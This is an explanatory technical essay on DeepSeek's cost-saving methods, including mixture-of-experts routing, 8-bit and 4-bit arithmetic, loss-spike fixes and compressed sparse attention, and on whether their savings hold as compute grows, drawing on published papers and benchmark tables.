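Mixture of experts and 8-bit arithmetic, two of DeepSeek's methods, directly reduce the cost of pretraining. Either could save less in a larger run, because a bigger set of experts is harder to use evenly and small rounding errors matter more as a model improves. DeepSeek has since used both methods in a model with more than twice as many parameters as V3, and other researchers have measured how the saving from mixture of experts changes with compute.

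### How the router and the experts work

Nearly all language models are stacks of layers, and each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. In an ordinary, or dense, model, every token passes through the same large feed-forward network in each layer. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that network with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token.

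He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts*, set out the usual mathematics. For a token with vector x, the router computes a score for every expert m. In the simplest case the score is linear,

s_m(x) = β_m · x + α_m,

where training sets the numbers β_m and α_m. The layer keeps the K experts with the highest scores and converts those scores into weights that add up to one:

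g_m(x) = exp(s_m(x)) ÷ (the sum of exp(s_j(x)) over the K chosen experts).

The layer's output is the weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs. Suppose four experts score 2.0, 1.0, 0.9 and −1.0 and K is 2. The experts with scores of 2.0 and 1.0 run, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the other two are skipped for this token. DeepSeek's models follow the same steps but use other functions to turn the router's output into scores.

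DeepSeek uses many small experts instead of a few large ones, a design known as fine-grained experts. The advantage is that each layer can combine its experts in more ways. A layer that picks 2 of 16 experts has 120 possible combinations. Splitting each expert into four and picking 8 of 64 takes the same amount of computation but raises the number of combinations to 4.4 billion. Each layer of V4-Pro, DeepSeek's largest model, has 384 of these experts and picks six for each token.

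The layer also has one shared expert, which processes every token regardless of the router and adds its result to the output. He and colleagues show mathematically why this helps. The shared expert learns the patterns common to all text, so the other experts don't each have to learn them, and what remains is a simpler problem.

Without correction, a router may send most tokens to a few experts. Because the experts sit on different chips, the chips with unpopular experts then sit idle until the busy ones finish, and the unpopular experts learn little. The older remedy adds a penalty for uneven use to the training loss, but this interferes with training the model to predict text. DeepSeek instead gives each expert a bias, which the layer adds to the expert's score when choosing experts but not when computing their weights. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes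 a model trained on AMD chips that copies this method. After each training step, each bias changes by 0.001 in the direction that evens the load.

In the example above, suppose the expert with a score of 1.0 has received too many tokens and its bias has fallen to −0.2. Its adjusted score is 0.8, so the expert with 0.9 takes its place. The weights still come from the original scores of 2.0 and 0.9, which gives 0.75 and 0.25. The bias changes which experts run without distorting how the layer combines them. DeepSeek's V4 still uses a very small version of the old penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

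DeepSeek's newer models use a smaller share of their parameters for each token than V3 does. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, or 5.5%. V4-Pro uses 49 billion of 1.6 trillion, or 3.1% (DeepSeek, *DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). V4.1-Flash uses 16 billion of 552 billion, or 2.9%, when it writes an answer (DeepSeek, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026).

### Whether the saving grows with compute

The most direct measurements come from *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), for which the Ling team at the Chinese company Ant Group trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They define efficiency leverage as the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute a mixture-of-experts model needs to reach the same loss. To make the comparison fair, they first worked out the best learning rate, batch size and balance between model size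 and training data for each kind of model.

Their experiments varied the share of experts that run for each token from 100% down to 0.8%. At every budget, the smallest share gave the lowest loss. For any fixed share, the leverage rose with compute. For a model that runs 3.1% of its experts and has experts of about the best size, their fitted coefficients give approximately

leverage ≈ 7.2 × (C ÷ 10^22)^0.10,

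where C is training compute in FLOP. Each tenfold increase in compute raises the leverage by about 26%. The formula gives 4.6 at 10^20 FLOP, 7.2 at 10^22 and about 14 at the size of V4-Pro's training run.

If that trend continues, mixture-of-experts models would slightly increase the advantage of the developer with more compute. A laboratory with ten times its rival's compute would have 12.6 times its rival's effective compute once both had adopted the method. This differs considerably from the sufficiency view, but it also means that developers would get most of the saving however much compute they have.

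The trend may not continue that far. Tian and colleagues measured leverage only up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP, and V4-Pro's run was about 30,000 times larger. They tested one prediction beyond the measured range by training a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. Their final losses were within about 0.01 of each other, and the mixture-of-experts model averaged 45.5 across the team's benchmarks against 44.0 for the dense model. This supports a leverage of about seven at that scale. But the mixture-of-experts model did much worse on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, where it scored 35.7 against the dense model's 48.0.

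In 2022, Clark and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion, finding that the advantage of experts faded in larger models. Tian and colleagues think this was because the earlier team trained every model on the same amount of text. A mixture-of-experts model does best with less computation per token and more tokens than a dense model. At 10^20 FLOP, the fitted scaling laws of Tian and colleagues call for about 35% less computation per token and about 54% more data. A fixed dataset therefore leaves the mixture-of-experts model undertrained. The explanation is plausible, and it implies that a developer who scales up with experts needs a lot of good text.

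Abnar, Shah and colleagues at Apple (2025) also found no sign that the benefit fades with scale. In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, they trained models at several compute budgets and varied the fraction of inactive experts. Models with more inactive experts reached lower loss at every budget, and the size of the improvement did not change noticeably as the budget grew. This is consistent with the growing leverage that Tian and colleagues found. Loss falls more slowly as compute rises, so at larger budgets a dense model needs a larger multiple of its compute to match the same reduction in loss.

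Abnar and colleagues also found that loss does not always predict how well a model performs. Models with equal loss did equally well on most kinds of task, however many of their experts were inactive, but those with more inactive experts did worse on reading comprehension. The researchers suspect that these models do too little computation per token for tasks that need some reasoning, though they say this needs further analysis. They found that writing out intermediate steps helped mixture-of-experts models more than dense models with a similar number of active parameters. If they are right, R1's long reasoning suits V3's architecture particularly well, because it adds back some of the computation that the architecture saves.

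Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) presents a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that pushed the idea further, with 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. According to *kimi K2*, an online summary of that report, Moonshot's experiments showed that a model with 48 experts for every active one needed 1.69 times less compute than a model with 8. The saving is useful but requires six times as many experts.

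Storing all the experts takes a lot of memory. At one byte per parameter, V4-Pro's weights take up 1.6 terabytes, which would fill twenty 80-gigabyte chips, and training needs more memory for other data. When Abnar and colleagues held the total number of parameters fixed, the best fraction of inactive experts fell as compute rose. A developer with a larger compute budget therefore has to build a larger model to keep the full benefit of inactive experts, which again favours companies with many chips.

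FLOP counts also leave out the time that chips spend exchanging data. In a mixture-of-experts layer, each token's vector travels to the chips that hold its experts, and the results travel back. Liu and colleagues rearranged their model so that chips could keep calculating during these exchanges, which raised training speed by 12.7%. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that their leverage counts only theoretical operations, so the real saving in chip-hours is probably smaller than sevenfold. The difference may be large, since V3's chips ran at only 23% of their peak speed.

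The benefits of other methods can depend heavily on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older type of network. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. The team then extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023. It attributed 88% of the progress it could account for, on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data, both of which have benefits that depend on scale. The team concluded that developers with large budgets had gained far more from algorithmic progress than developers with small budgets.

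That conclusion rests on models with at most 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation is very long. It is also weak evidence about mixture-of-experts models, because the team did not test them and instead took a constant twofold saving from earlier literature. The measurements by Tian and colleagues are better evidence. The finding that savings overlap is more useful for anyone adopting several of DeepSeek's methods together. A group of improvements would have cut compute by a factor of 21.7 if their separate effects multiplied, but together they cut it by a factor of only 7.9.

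Researchers disagree about how general the pattern is. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted statistical models to historical results and found that changes in how performance scales with compute played a negligible part. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the newer finding but offers another explanation, which is that developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were building ever larger models and looked for such methods. If so, a company with few chips could find methods that help small runs just as much. DeepSeek had good reason to look for those, yet its mixture-of-experts design seems to help large runs at least as much as small ones.

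### Eight-bit and four-bit numbers

Low-precision training also saves money, by using fewer bits to store each number. A chip stores a decimal number as a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a few binary digits that set its value within that scale. Training traditionally used 16 or 32 bits per number. FP8 uses eight, which takes half the memory of 16 bits and lets chips that support it do about twice as many operations per second.

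The difficulty with FP8 is its narrow range. In the common version, the largest number is 448 and the smallest positive number is about 0.002. Suppose a table of weights has one entry of 1,000 and many entries near 0.001. To fit the large entry, the program has to multiply the whole table by 0.448. The small entries then become about 0.0004, which rounds to zero, so the information in them is lost.

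DeepSeek uses fine-grained scaling, which divides the weights into blocks of 128 by 128 numbers and gives each block its own scaling factor. An unusually large number therefore reduces precision only within its own block. DeepSeek also keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights, so that thousands of tiny adjustments can add up instead of being lost to rounding.

In trial runs for V3, DeepSeek found that FP8 changed the loss by less than 0.25% compared with 16-bit training. Even a small increase in loss can take a lot of compute to offset when the loss is already close to its floor. By the formula that Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson used for their two developers, a model trained with V3's compute would need about 20% more compute to offset a 0.25% increase. At 10^26 FLOP, it would need about 35% more. These are upper limits, since the true error may be much smaller than 0.25% and part of it is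 random variation between runs. Even at these limits, doubling the speed of most operations would more than make up for the extra compute. But developers can't assume that an error too small to matter in V3 would also be too small to matter in a run thirty times larger.

With V4, DeepSeek moved some numbers to FP4, a four-bit format with only eight possible magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. FP4 requires much smaller blocks, and in V4 each block of 32 weights shares a scaling factor. DeepSeek applied FP4 mainly to the experts' weights, which take up most of the memory. It did this during post-training, so FP4 did not make V4's pretraining cheaper.

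The procedure, called quantization-aware training, produces weights that still work after rounding. At each training step, the program rounds the master copy of the expert weights to FP4, converts the rounded values to FP8, and calculates with those. The conversion to FP8 loses nothing because FP8 has a wider range. The program then applies the resulting corrections to the unrounded master copy. When the model generates text, either for users or for reinforcement learning, it uses the FP4 weights directly.

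The benefit so far is lower memory use and less time spent reading the weights. Current chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit number no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers, though DeepSeek estimates that future chips could do it a third more efficiently. The existing savings still lower the cost of reinforcement learning by making generation cheaper.

Nvidia's own 4-bit format, NVFP4, shares a scaling factor among only 16 numbers and adds a second factor for the whole table. DeepSeek adapted the format for the KV cache of V4.1-Flash and dropped the second factor. It could do this because the format can still represent numbers up to 2,688 without it, and the largest number DeepSeek saw in the cache during training was around 10. DeepSeek kept the cache for the most recent tokens in FP8 because further rounding did more harm there.

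Pretraining in four bits is harder than storing finished weights or cached data that way, because rounding errors in training affect every later update. DeepSeek's work therefore supports using FP8 for large pretraining runs and FP4 to make the resulting models cheaper to run.

### Loss spikes

Besides causing rounding problems, very large numbers sometimes make the loss jump suddenly during training, which engineers call a spike. The model may recover by itself, or the developer may have to return to an earlier checkpoint and repeat the work. DeepSeek never had to go back during V3's main run. With V4, it reports "notable instability challenges", and going back helped only temporarily because the spikes returned.

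DeepSeek traced the spikes to extreme values inside the mixture-of-experts layers and found that the router seemed to make them worse. It responded with two techniques.

**Anticipatory Routing** chooses the experts for each training step using parameters from several steps earlier, then processes the tokens with the current parameters. Normally, the current parameters are used for both. Using older parameters to choose the experts breaks the cycle in which an extreme value changes the routing and the new routing produces further extreme values. Each step takes about 20% longer this way, so DeepSeek's system uses the technique only after detecting a spike. It goes back a short way in training, runs in this mode for a while, and then returns to normal. DeepSeek says the total overhead was negligible.

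**SwiGLU clamping** limits the extreme values directly. Inside each expert, the SwiGLU function multiplies two numbers, so two fairly large inputs can produce a very large output. DeepSeek restricted one of them to between −10 and 10 and capped the other at 10, which keeps the product roughly between −100 and 100.

DeepSeek reports that both techniques worked without reducing the quality of the model, but says it has no full theoretical understanding of why. Without one, a team can't predict how large a training run can get before the techniques stop working. It has to find out by experiment, which is expensive at this scale.

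V4 also needed a precaution in the connections between its layers, which carry information along several parallel streams instead of one. An earlier version of this design often became unstable when DeepSeek stacked many layers. The team solved this by requiring the tables of numbers that mix the streams to contain no negative numbers and to have every row and column add up to one. Such tables can't amplify a signal, however many are applied in sequence.

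Size alone doesn't explain the loss spikes. Kimi Team reports that it trained Kimi K2, which has 1 trillion parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike. The team had focused on a different source of instability, the scores that attention uses to decide which earlier tokens matter. According to Kimi's page on the model, the program finds the largest score after each training step and, if it exceeds a threshold t, multiplies the weights that produce the scores by t divided by that score. By contrast, *Knocking-Heads Attention* (2025) reports many spikes in a mixture-of-experts model with only 6.1 billion parameters, and far fewer after a change to the model's attention.

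DeepSeek again used clamping when it trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens "with no instability". This result is encouraging, but the model has about a third of V4-Pro's parameters, so the result doesn't show that DeepSeek has solved instability at the larger size. So far, spikes have made scaling up more expensive and less predictable, but they haven't prevented it.

### What the larger base models gained

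DeepSeek's newer base models provide a test of the methods in full-sized runs. The company has not published compute totals for them, so the last column below gives estimates based on the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pretraining FLOP (author's estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
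| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |

The rule leaves out some of the attention computation on long texts, so the real totals are somewhat higher. The estimate for V4.1-Flash uses the 16 billion parameters that are active when the model generates text, rather than the 8 billion that are active when it reads a prompt, because the model has to predict every token during training.

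V4-Pro took about three times as much compute as V3, and a quarter as much as Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B. It would take an increase of ten or a hundred times over V3 to settle whether the efficiency gains last. DeepSeek has therefore shown that its methods work in a larger model, but has not yet tried them at the compute levels of the largest American runs.

DeepSeek tested its base models on its own benchmark system. V3.2, in the first column of scores, is a later version of V3 with the same number of parameters.

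| Benchmark | What it tests | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 65.5 | 68.3 | 73.5 | 74.1 |
| SuperGPQA | Specialist knowledge | 45.0 | 46.5 | 53.9 | 53.1 |
| SimpleQA Verified | Short factual questions | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 | 42.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Mixed reasoning | 87.6 | 86.9 | 87.5 | 86.1 |
| BigCodeBench | Programming with libraries | 63.9 | 56.8 | 59.2 | 60.6 |
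| HumanEval | Short programs | 62.8 | 69.5 | 76.8 | 79.4 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 60.5 | 57.4 | 64.5 | 61.1 |
| MGSM | School mathematics in several languages | 81.3 | 85.7 | 84.4 | 80.2 |
| CMath | School mathematics in Chinese | 92.6 | 93.6 | 90.9 | – |
| LongBench-V2 | Long documents | 40.2 | 44.7 | 51.5 | 45.2 |

Comparing V4-Flash with V4-Pro is the fairest test of extra compute, because DeepSeek built them at the same time, with nearly the same architecture and almost the same number of training tokens. With 3.9 times the compute, V4-Pro scored higher on 22 of the 24 benchmarks in DeepSeek's V4 report, including by about seven points on SuperGPQA, HumanEval, MATH and LongBench-V2. The exceptions were MGSM and CMath, where both models scored near the maximum. Compared with V3.2, V4-Pro scored nearly five points lower on BigCodeBench and the same on BIG-Bench Hard.

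The comparison shows that more compute still improved a model of this type at nearly 10^25 FLOP, as the reinvestment view requires. It doesn't show how much compute the mixture-of-experts design saved at that size, because DeepSeek did not train a dense model of similar ability to compare it with.

By far the largest gain was in recalling facts. V4-Pro scored 25 points higher than V4-Flash on SimpleQA Verified and 29 points higher on a similar test, FACTS Parametric. Total parameters probably explain much of this, since a model can store facts in experts that it seldom uses. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) supports this with a method that estimates a model's size from the obscure facts it can recall. For four Kimi models with 1 trillion total parameters, the estimates ranged from 682 billion to 1.4 trillion, much closer to the total than to K2's 32 billion active parameters. But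 size can't be the whole explanation, because V3.2 has more than twice V4-Flash's parameters and recalled slightly less.

V4-Flash is also evidence that efficiency kept improving after V3. It beat V3.2 on 17 of the 24 benchmarks, although its pretraining took about a quarter less compute than V3's. It did worse in areas such as competition mathematics and BigCodeBench.

DeepSeek makes a stronger claim for V4.1-Flash, saying it performs "fully on par" with its predecessors, including V4-Pro, which took 2.2 times as much compute. The scores only partly support this. Of the 16 text benchmarks that DeepSeek reports for both models, V4.1-Flash leads V4-Pro on four, three of them in programming or mathematics. V4-Pro leads on the other 12, including by 13 points on SimpleQA Verified and six on LongBench-V2. Small differences in either direction mean little. For example, V4-Flash's score on AGIEval,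 an exam benchmark, rose from 82.6 to 83.9 between the two reports after DeepSeek began showing the model worked examples first.

DeepSeek's other evidence is more favourable. V4.1-Flash was 5% to 10% better than V4-Pro at predicting text from a private collection of internal documents, code and academic material. Because the collection is private, it is less likely than a public benchmark to have leaked into the training data. But DeepSeek chose it to resemble its own daily work, and V4.1-Flash had trained on more recent code, which may have given it an advantage on the code in the collection.

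Better data could account for much of the progress between these models. For V4, DeepSeek filtered out automatically generated web pages and added more long documents and text in more languages. For V4.1-Flash, it removed more low-quality machine-written text, tested data mixtures on a series of smaller models, and brought in specialists to judge quality. DeepSeek credits these changes with part of V4.1-Flash's results. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which most older web datasets differed in training efficiency by up to a factor of three. A difference that large would be enough to explain how V4.1-Flash came close to V4-Pro with 2.2 times less compute, even without any contribution from the new architecture.

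## Cheaper attention and longer reasoning

Mixture of experts and low-precision arithmetic save computation on every token, however long the text is, but attention takes more computation for each new token as the text grows. A reasoning model that writes tens of thousands of tokens before it answers therefore uses a growing share of its computation and memory on attention. DeepSeek has redesigned attention in its models several times, and argues that the savings could make reasoning better as well as more efficient.

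### Why long answers are expensive

In each attention layer, the model turns every token into a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. To process a new token, it compares that token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens. It converts the results into weights that add up to one and takes the weighted average of the earlier values. Large models do this many times in parallel, with separate sets of queries, keys and values called heads. Doubling the length of a text doubles the average number of comparisons per token, so the total rises about fourfold.

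Earlier tokens' keys and values don't change, so the model stores them in the KV cache and rereads them for every token it writes. *FengHuang* (2025), a paper on memory for AI chips, explains that the cache grows in proportion to both the length of each text and the number of texts the chips process at once. Chips work most efficiently on large batches, because they load each weight once and use it for every text in the batch. Long answers fill the memory with cache, which leaves room for fewer texts and makes each one more expensive to generate.

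Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because the model has to generate so many answers. A training cluster may also have to interrupt answers before they finish. DeepSeek saves the cache of unfinished answers so it can resume them later. Restarting them would favour short answers, which are more likely to finish before an interruption, and the model would learn to write shorter answers.

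### Multi-head latent attention

MLA, the method in V3 and R1, stores one short vector per token in each layer and derives the keys and values of all the heads from it. For a token with vector h, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives the calculation as

c = W_D h,  k = W_K c,  v = W_V c,

where training sets the three tables of numbers W_D, W_K and W_V. The compressed vector c has 512 numbers. A separate key of 64 numbers, which all the heads share, carries the token's position. The model caches only c and the position key.

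V3 has 61 layers with 128 heads each, and a head's key and value contain 128 numbers apiece. At two bytes per number, the cache for one token would be

ordinary attention: 61 × 128 × (128 + 128) × 2 ≈ 4,000,000 bytes

MLA: 61 × (512 + 64) × 2 ≈ 70,000 bytes.

That is a 57-fold reduction, but the practical advantage is smaller because other developers had also moved away from ordinary attention. Many use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives 327 kilobytes per token for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 kilobytes for Llama 3.1-405B. Compared with those models, V3's reduction is roughly five- to sevenfold.

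This adds up to a lot of memory in training. At each step of R1-Zero's training, the model wrote 512 answers. If it wrote them all at once and each reached 10,000 tokens, the cache would take up 360 gigabytes with MLA and 2.6 terabytes at Llama's rate. MLA doesn't seem to make the answers worse. Epoch AI notes that MLA outperformed grouped-query attention in DeepSeek's trials for V2, but is unsure how far to trust those results.

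MLA needs more arithmetic in return. Rebuilding every earlier key and value at each step would be wasteful, so the model works directly with the compressed vectors when it generates text. It can do this because

q · (W_K c) = (W_Kᵀ q) · c,

which means that it can transform the new token's query once instead of transforming every earlier key. But each head then compares 576 numbers instead of 192, and averages 512 instead of 128. Over all of V3's layers and heads, this comes to about 8.5 million multiplications for each earlier token. Attention therefore takes as much arithmetic as V3's 37 billion active parameters once the text reaches about 4,400 tokens. Epoch AI puts the crossover at around 5,000 tokens for V3 and 50,000 for Llama 3-70B.

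R1-Zero's answers averaged about 4,000 tokens by Epoch's estimate, so attention roughly doubled the arithmetic of generating them. Including the learning that followed, each token took about eight operations per active parameter instead of the usual six, a manageable increase of a third. At 128,000 tokens, however, attention would take almost 30 times as much arithmetic as the active parameters. MLA had greatly reduced the memory needed to store long answers, but DeepSeek still needed a way to process them with less computation.

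### Sparse and compressed attention

With V3.2, DeepSeek stopped running full attention over the whole text. A small component called the indexer first gives each earlier token s a rough score for its relevance to the new token t. In the notation of the DeepSeek report on V4, which uses the same method, the score is

I(t, s) = the sum over the indexer's heads of w × max(0, q · k),

where q and k are short queries and keys that belong to the indexer, and w is a weight that depends on the new token. The model then runs full attention on the highest-scoring tokens only. The indexer still has to score every earlier token, but with much less arithmetic for each. Choosing fewer tokens doesn't shrink the main cache, because a passage that is irrelevant to this token may be important to a later one.

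V4 replaces MLA with two designs that also shorten the stored text, and most of its layers alternate between them.

**Compressed sparse attention** merges every four tokens into one cache entry using a weighted average, with weights the model calculates. Neighbouring entries overlap, so each one draws on eight tokens. The indexer then selects the 1,024 most relevant entries in V4-Pro, or 512 in V4-Flash.

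**Heavily compressed attention** merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the entries.

In a text of one million tokens, a layer of the first kind has 250,000 entries and reads 0.4% of them in full. A layer of the second kind has about 7,800 entries and reads them all, which gives it a coarse view of the whole text. Both also read the most recent 128 tokens uncompressed, since nearby tokens tend to matter most. To save more memory and computation, DeepSeek stores most of each entry as 8-bit numbers and runs the indexer's comparisons in 4-bit numbers. It also rounds the indexer's scores from 32 bits to 16, which doubles the speed of selection while still finding 99.7% of the right entries.

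With a context of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's FLOP for each new token and 10% of its cache, and the smaller V4-Flash needs 10% of the FLOP and 7% of the cache. The savings shrink as the context gets shorter. On a short question, attention uses little compute, so V4-Pro probably costs more to run than V3.2 because it has a third more active parameters.

The new design also reduces the compute needed to train on long texts. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash with full attention for the first trillion tokens, then introduced sparse attention when it lengthened the training texts to 64,000 tokens. It trained V4-Pro with full attention for longer before making the switch. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash with sparse attention from the beginning, on texts of 64,000 tokens.

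### Sharing one cache between many layers

In most models, every layer keeps its own cache. V4.1-Flash has 40 layers, but only four create cache entries that cover the whole text. Another four search those entries and make their own selection, and 30 reuse both the entries and an earlier layer's selection. The first two layers read only the most recent tokens.

The model also divides its layers into an encoder of 20 and a decoder of 20. The decoder takes its long-range keys and values from the encoder's final output, so most of a prompt can skip the decoder. V4.1-Flash therefore uses half as many parameters for each token it reads as for each token it writes, which nearly halves the computation needed for reading. Reading is a large part of the work for agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, because they take in long files and tool results.

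The size of the cache follows from these choices. An entry consists of 512 four-bit numbers with 32 one-byte scaling factors, and an indexer key of 128 four-bit numbers with four scaling factors. Together they take up 356 bytes. Three encoder layers store one entry for every two tokens, and one decoder layer stores an entry for every token, so each token takes

3 × 356 ÷ 2 + 356 = 890 bytes,

which is the figure that DeepSeek reports. The table compares it with earlier designs.

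| Model | Type of attention | Cache per token | Cache for 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | Grouped-query | 516 KB | 66 GB |
| V3 | MLA | 70 KB | 9 GB |
| V4-Pro | Compressed | about 5 KB | 0.6 GB |
| V4-Flash | Compressed | about 3.6 KB | 0.5 GB |
| V4.1-Flash | Compressed and shared | 0.89 KB | 0.1 GB |

The V4-Pro and V4-Flash figures are estimates. The first is based on DeepSeek's statement that V4's cache is about 2% of the size of a common grouped-query design's, and the second on its statement that V4.1-Flash needs a quarter as much cache as V4-Flash. The last three rows leave out the uncompressed recent tokens, whose cache stays the same size however long the text gets. From V3 to V4.1-Flash, the cache per token shrank 79-fold. Storing four-bit instead of 16-bit numbers accounts for a factor of just under four, and the changes to attention account for the rest.

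V4.1-Flash also limits how much its indexers search. The first indexer in the decoder scores every entry and selects up to 16,384 promising positions, and later indexers score only those. As a result, each generated token takes only a quarter more FLOP at a context of one million tokens than at 4,000.

### How much longer reasoning helps

A smaller cache can make a model more capable only if longer reasoning improves its answers and cost or memory was keeping the reasoning short. For V4, DeepSeek argues that the growing amount of computation needed for attention was limiting the gains from using more computation on each answer. V4 has three modes, one without reasoning and two with increasing amounts of it. The table shows V4-Pro's scores in each.

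| Benchmark | What it tests | No reasoning | High | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields (%) | 7.7 | 34.5 | 37.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science (%) | 72.9 | 89.1 | 90.1 |
| HMMT, February 2026 | Competition mathematics (%) | 31.7 | 94.0 | 95.2 |
| Apex | Very hard competition mathematics (%) | 0.4 | 27.4 | 38.3 |
| SimpleQA Verified | Short factual questions (%) | 45.0 | 46.2 | 57.9 |
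| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software (%) | 73.6 | 79.4 | 80.6 |
| Terminal Bench 2.0 | Tasks on a computer's command line (%) | 59.1 | 63.3 | 67.9 |
| MCPAtlas | Using outside software tools (%) | 69.4 | 74.2 | 73.6 |

Some reasoning greatly improves scores in mathematics and science, but the benefit of adding more varies by benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, the first increase in reasoning adds 27 points and the second adds three. The second increase adds only about one point on GPQA, HMMT and SWE-bench, and the MCPAtlas score falls slightly. HMMT scores have little room to rise above 94%, but scores on Humanity's Last Exam have plenty, so the 100% limit can't explain all of the flattening. The second increase adds 11 points on Apex, and on Terminal Bench it adds slightly more than the first.

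The modes differ in training and instructions as well as reasoning length. DeepSeek trained specialist models for each mode with different context limits and penalties for long answers, then combined them into one model. In Max mode, it adds an instruction to reason exhaustively and, for mathematics, a request for a rigorous proof. For the knowledge and reasoning tests, it allowed 8,000 tokens without reasoning, 128,000 in High mode and 384,000 in Max. The table therefore measures the combined effect of all these differences.

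On some tests, longer reasoning can make up for a nearly fourfold difference in pretraining compute. In Max mode, the smaller V4-Flash scores 34.8 on Humanity's Last Exam and 33.0 on Apex, against 34.5 and 27.4 for V4-Pro in High mode. But V4-Flash still trails by 12 points on SimpleQA Verified and by six on Terminal Bench. With both models in Max mode, V4-Pro leads on all four tests. This supports the reinvestment view over the sufficiency view, because a developer with a large budget can have both the bigger model and the longer reasoning.

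V4.1-Flash allows a cleaner test of how answer length affects performance. It has an effort setting from 1 to 100, and DeepSeek trained it on the same problems at several settings, penalizing length less at higher ones. Raising the setting from 25 to 100 made answers about 2.5 times as long and raised the average score on eight knowledge and reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%. The score on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, rose from 66.0% to 74.2%, and the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 82.4% to 90.6%.

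Most of the improvement came early. Settings of 60 to 80 gave most of the accuracy of the highest setting for less than half its tokens, and the last step made agents' work 1.6 to 1.8 times as long for little benefit. The average also hides a very uneven pattern. Apex rose by 40 points, from 25.3% to 65.6%, as its answers grew from 29,000 tokens to 86,000, and this one benchmark supplied more than half of the average gain. GPQA rose by 1.3 points. (The Apex scores are not comparable with those in the table, because DeepSeek's later report gives V4-Pro 65.3% on that benchmark instead of 38.3%.)

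This is roughly what we would expect if each problem needs a certain amount of reasoning and most benchmark problems don't need much. DeepSeek based its effort setting on a similar idea, assuming for simplicity that the benefit of each further token falls exponentially as an answer gets longer. Under that assumption, extending the answer to the same problem can't keep producing large gains. But more efficient attention lets the model attempt problems that need more reasoning than would otherwise be practical, and Apex had many of these.

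Results on long tasks suggest the same thing. On FrontierSWE v2, a set of large software projects, V4.1-Flash scored 10.5% with a one-hour limit and 28.2% with 20 hours. A team of agents running the same model went from 13.5% to 32.9%. On ProgramBench, where models rebuild whole programs, the team's score peaked at eight hours, although DeepSeek allowed up to 12. These results are preliminary and come from the best configurations DeepSeek found. The hours also include time spent running tools, so the results are only indirect evidence about the length of reasoning.

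Longer contexts can also improve an agent's memory. V3.2 discarded its earlier reasoning whenever the user sent a new message, and then had to reconstruct its progress. When V4 uses tools, it keeps all of its reasoning throughout the conversation. More efficient attention also allows longer attempts in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek found that raising the limit to one million tokens kept improving V4.1-Flash on very long tasks, such as those in Terminal-Bench 3.0. This is the best evidence that the efficiency gains raise capability, since the model learned from attempts that would have required far more compute with V3's attention.

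### Limits at long range

V4 can process a million tokens, but its accuracy on MRCR, a test of finding particular passages in a long conversation, stays steady only up to 128,000 tokens and then visibly declines. At one million tokens, V4-Pro scores 83.5, compared with 92.9 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 76.3 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The order is the same on CorpusQA, which is closer to real use and asks questions about large collections of documents, with V4-Pro scoring 62.0, Opus 71.7 and Gemini 53.8. DeepSeek ran all of these tests itself and left out OpenAI's GPT-5.4 because the service failed to answer many of DeepSeek's queries.

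Reasoning beyond High mode does little to close the gap. V4-Pro's MRCR score rises from 44.7 without reasoning to 83.3 in High mode, but Max mode adds only 0.2. The models differ in too many ways to tell how much of the remaining gap comes from compression. Compression is a plausible cause, because a layer that reads only 0.4% of its entries in full can miss a relevant one, and averaging over 128 tokens loses detail.

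The decline in retrieval may matter less for reasoning than for searching documents. Even at the highest effort, V4.1-Flash's answers on Apex averaged 86,000 tokens, within the range where V4's retrieval is steady. Agents are more likely to be affected, because their files, results and earlier reasoning can add up to several hundred thousand tokens.

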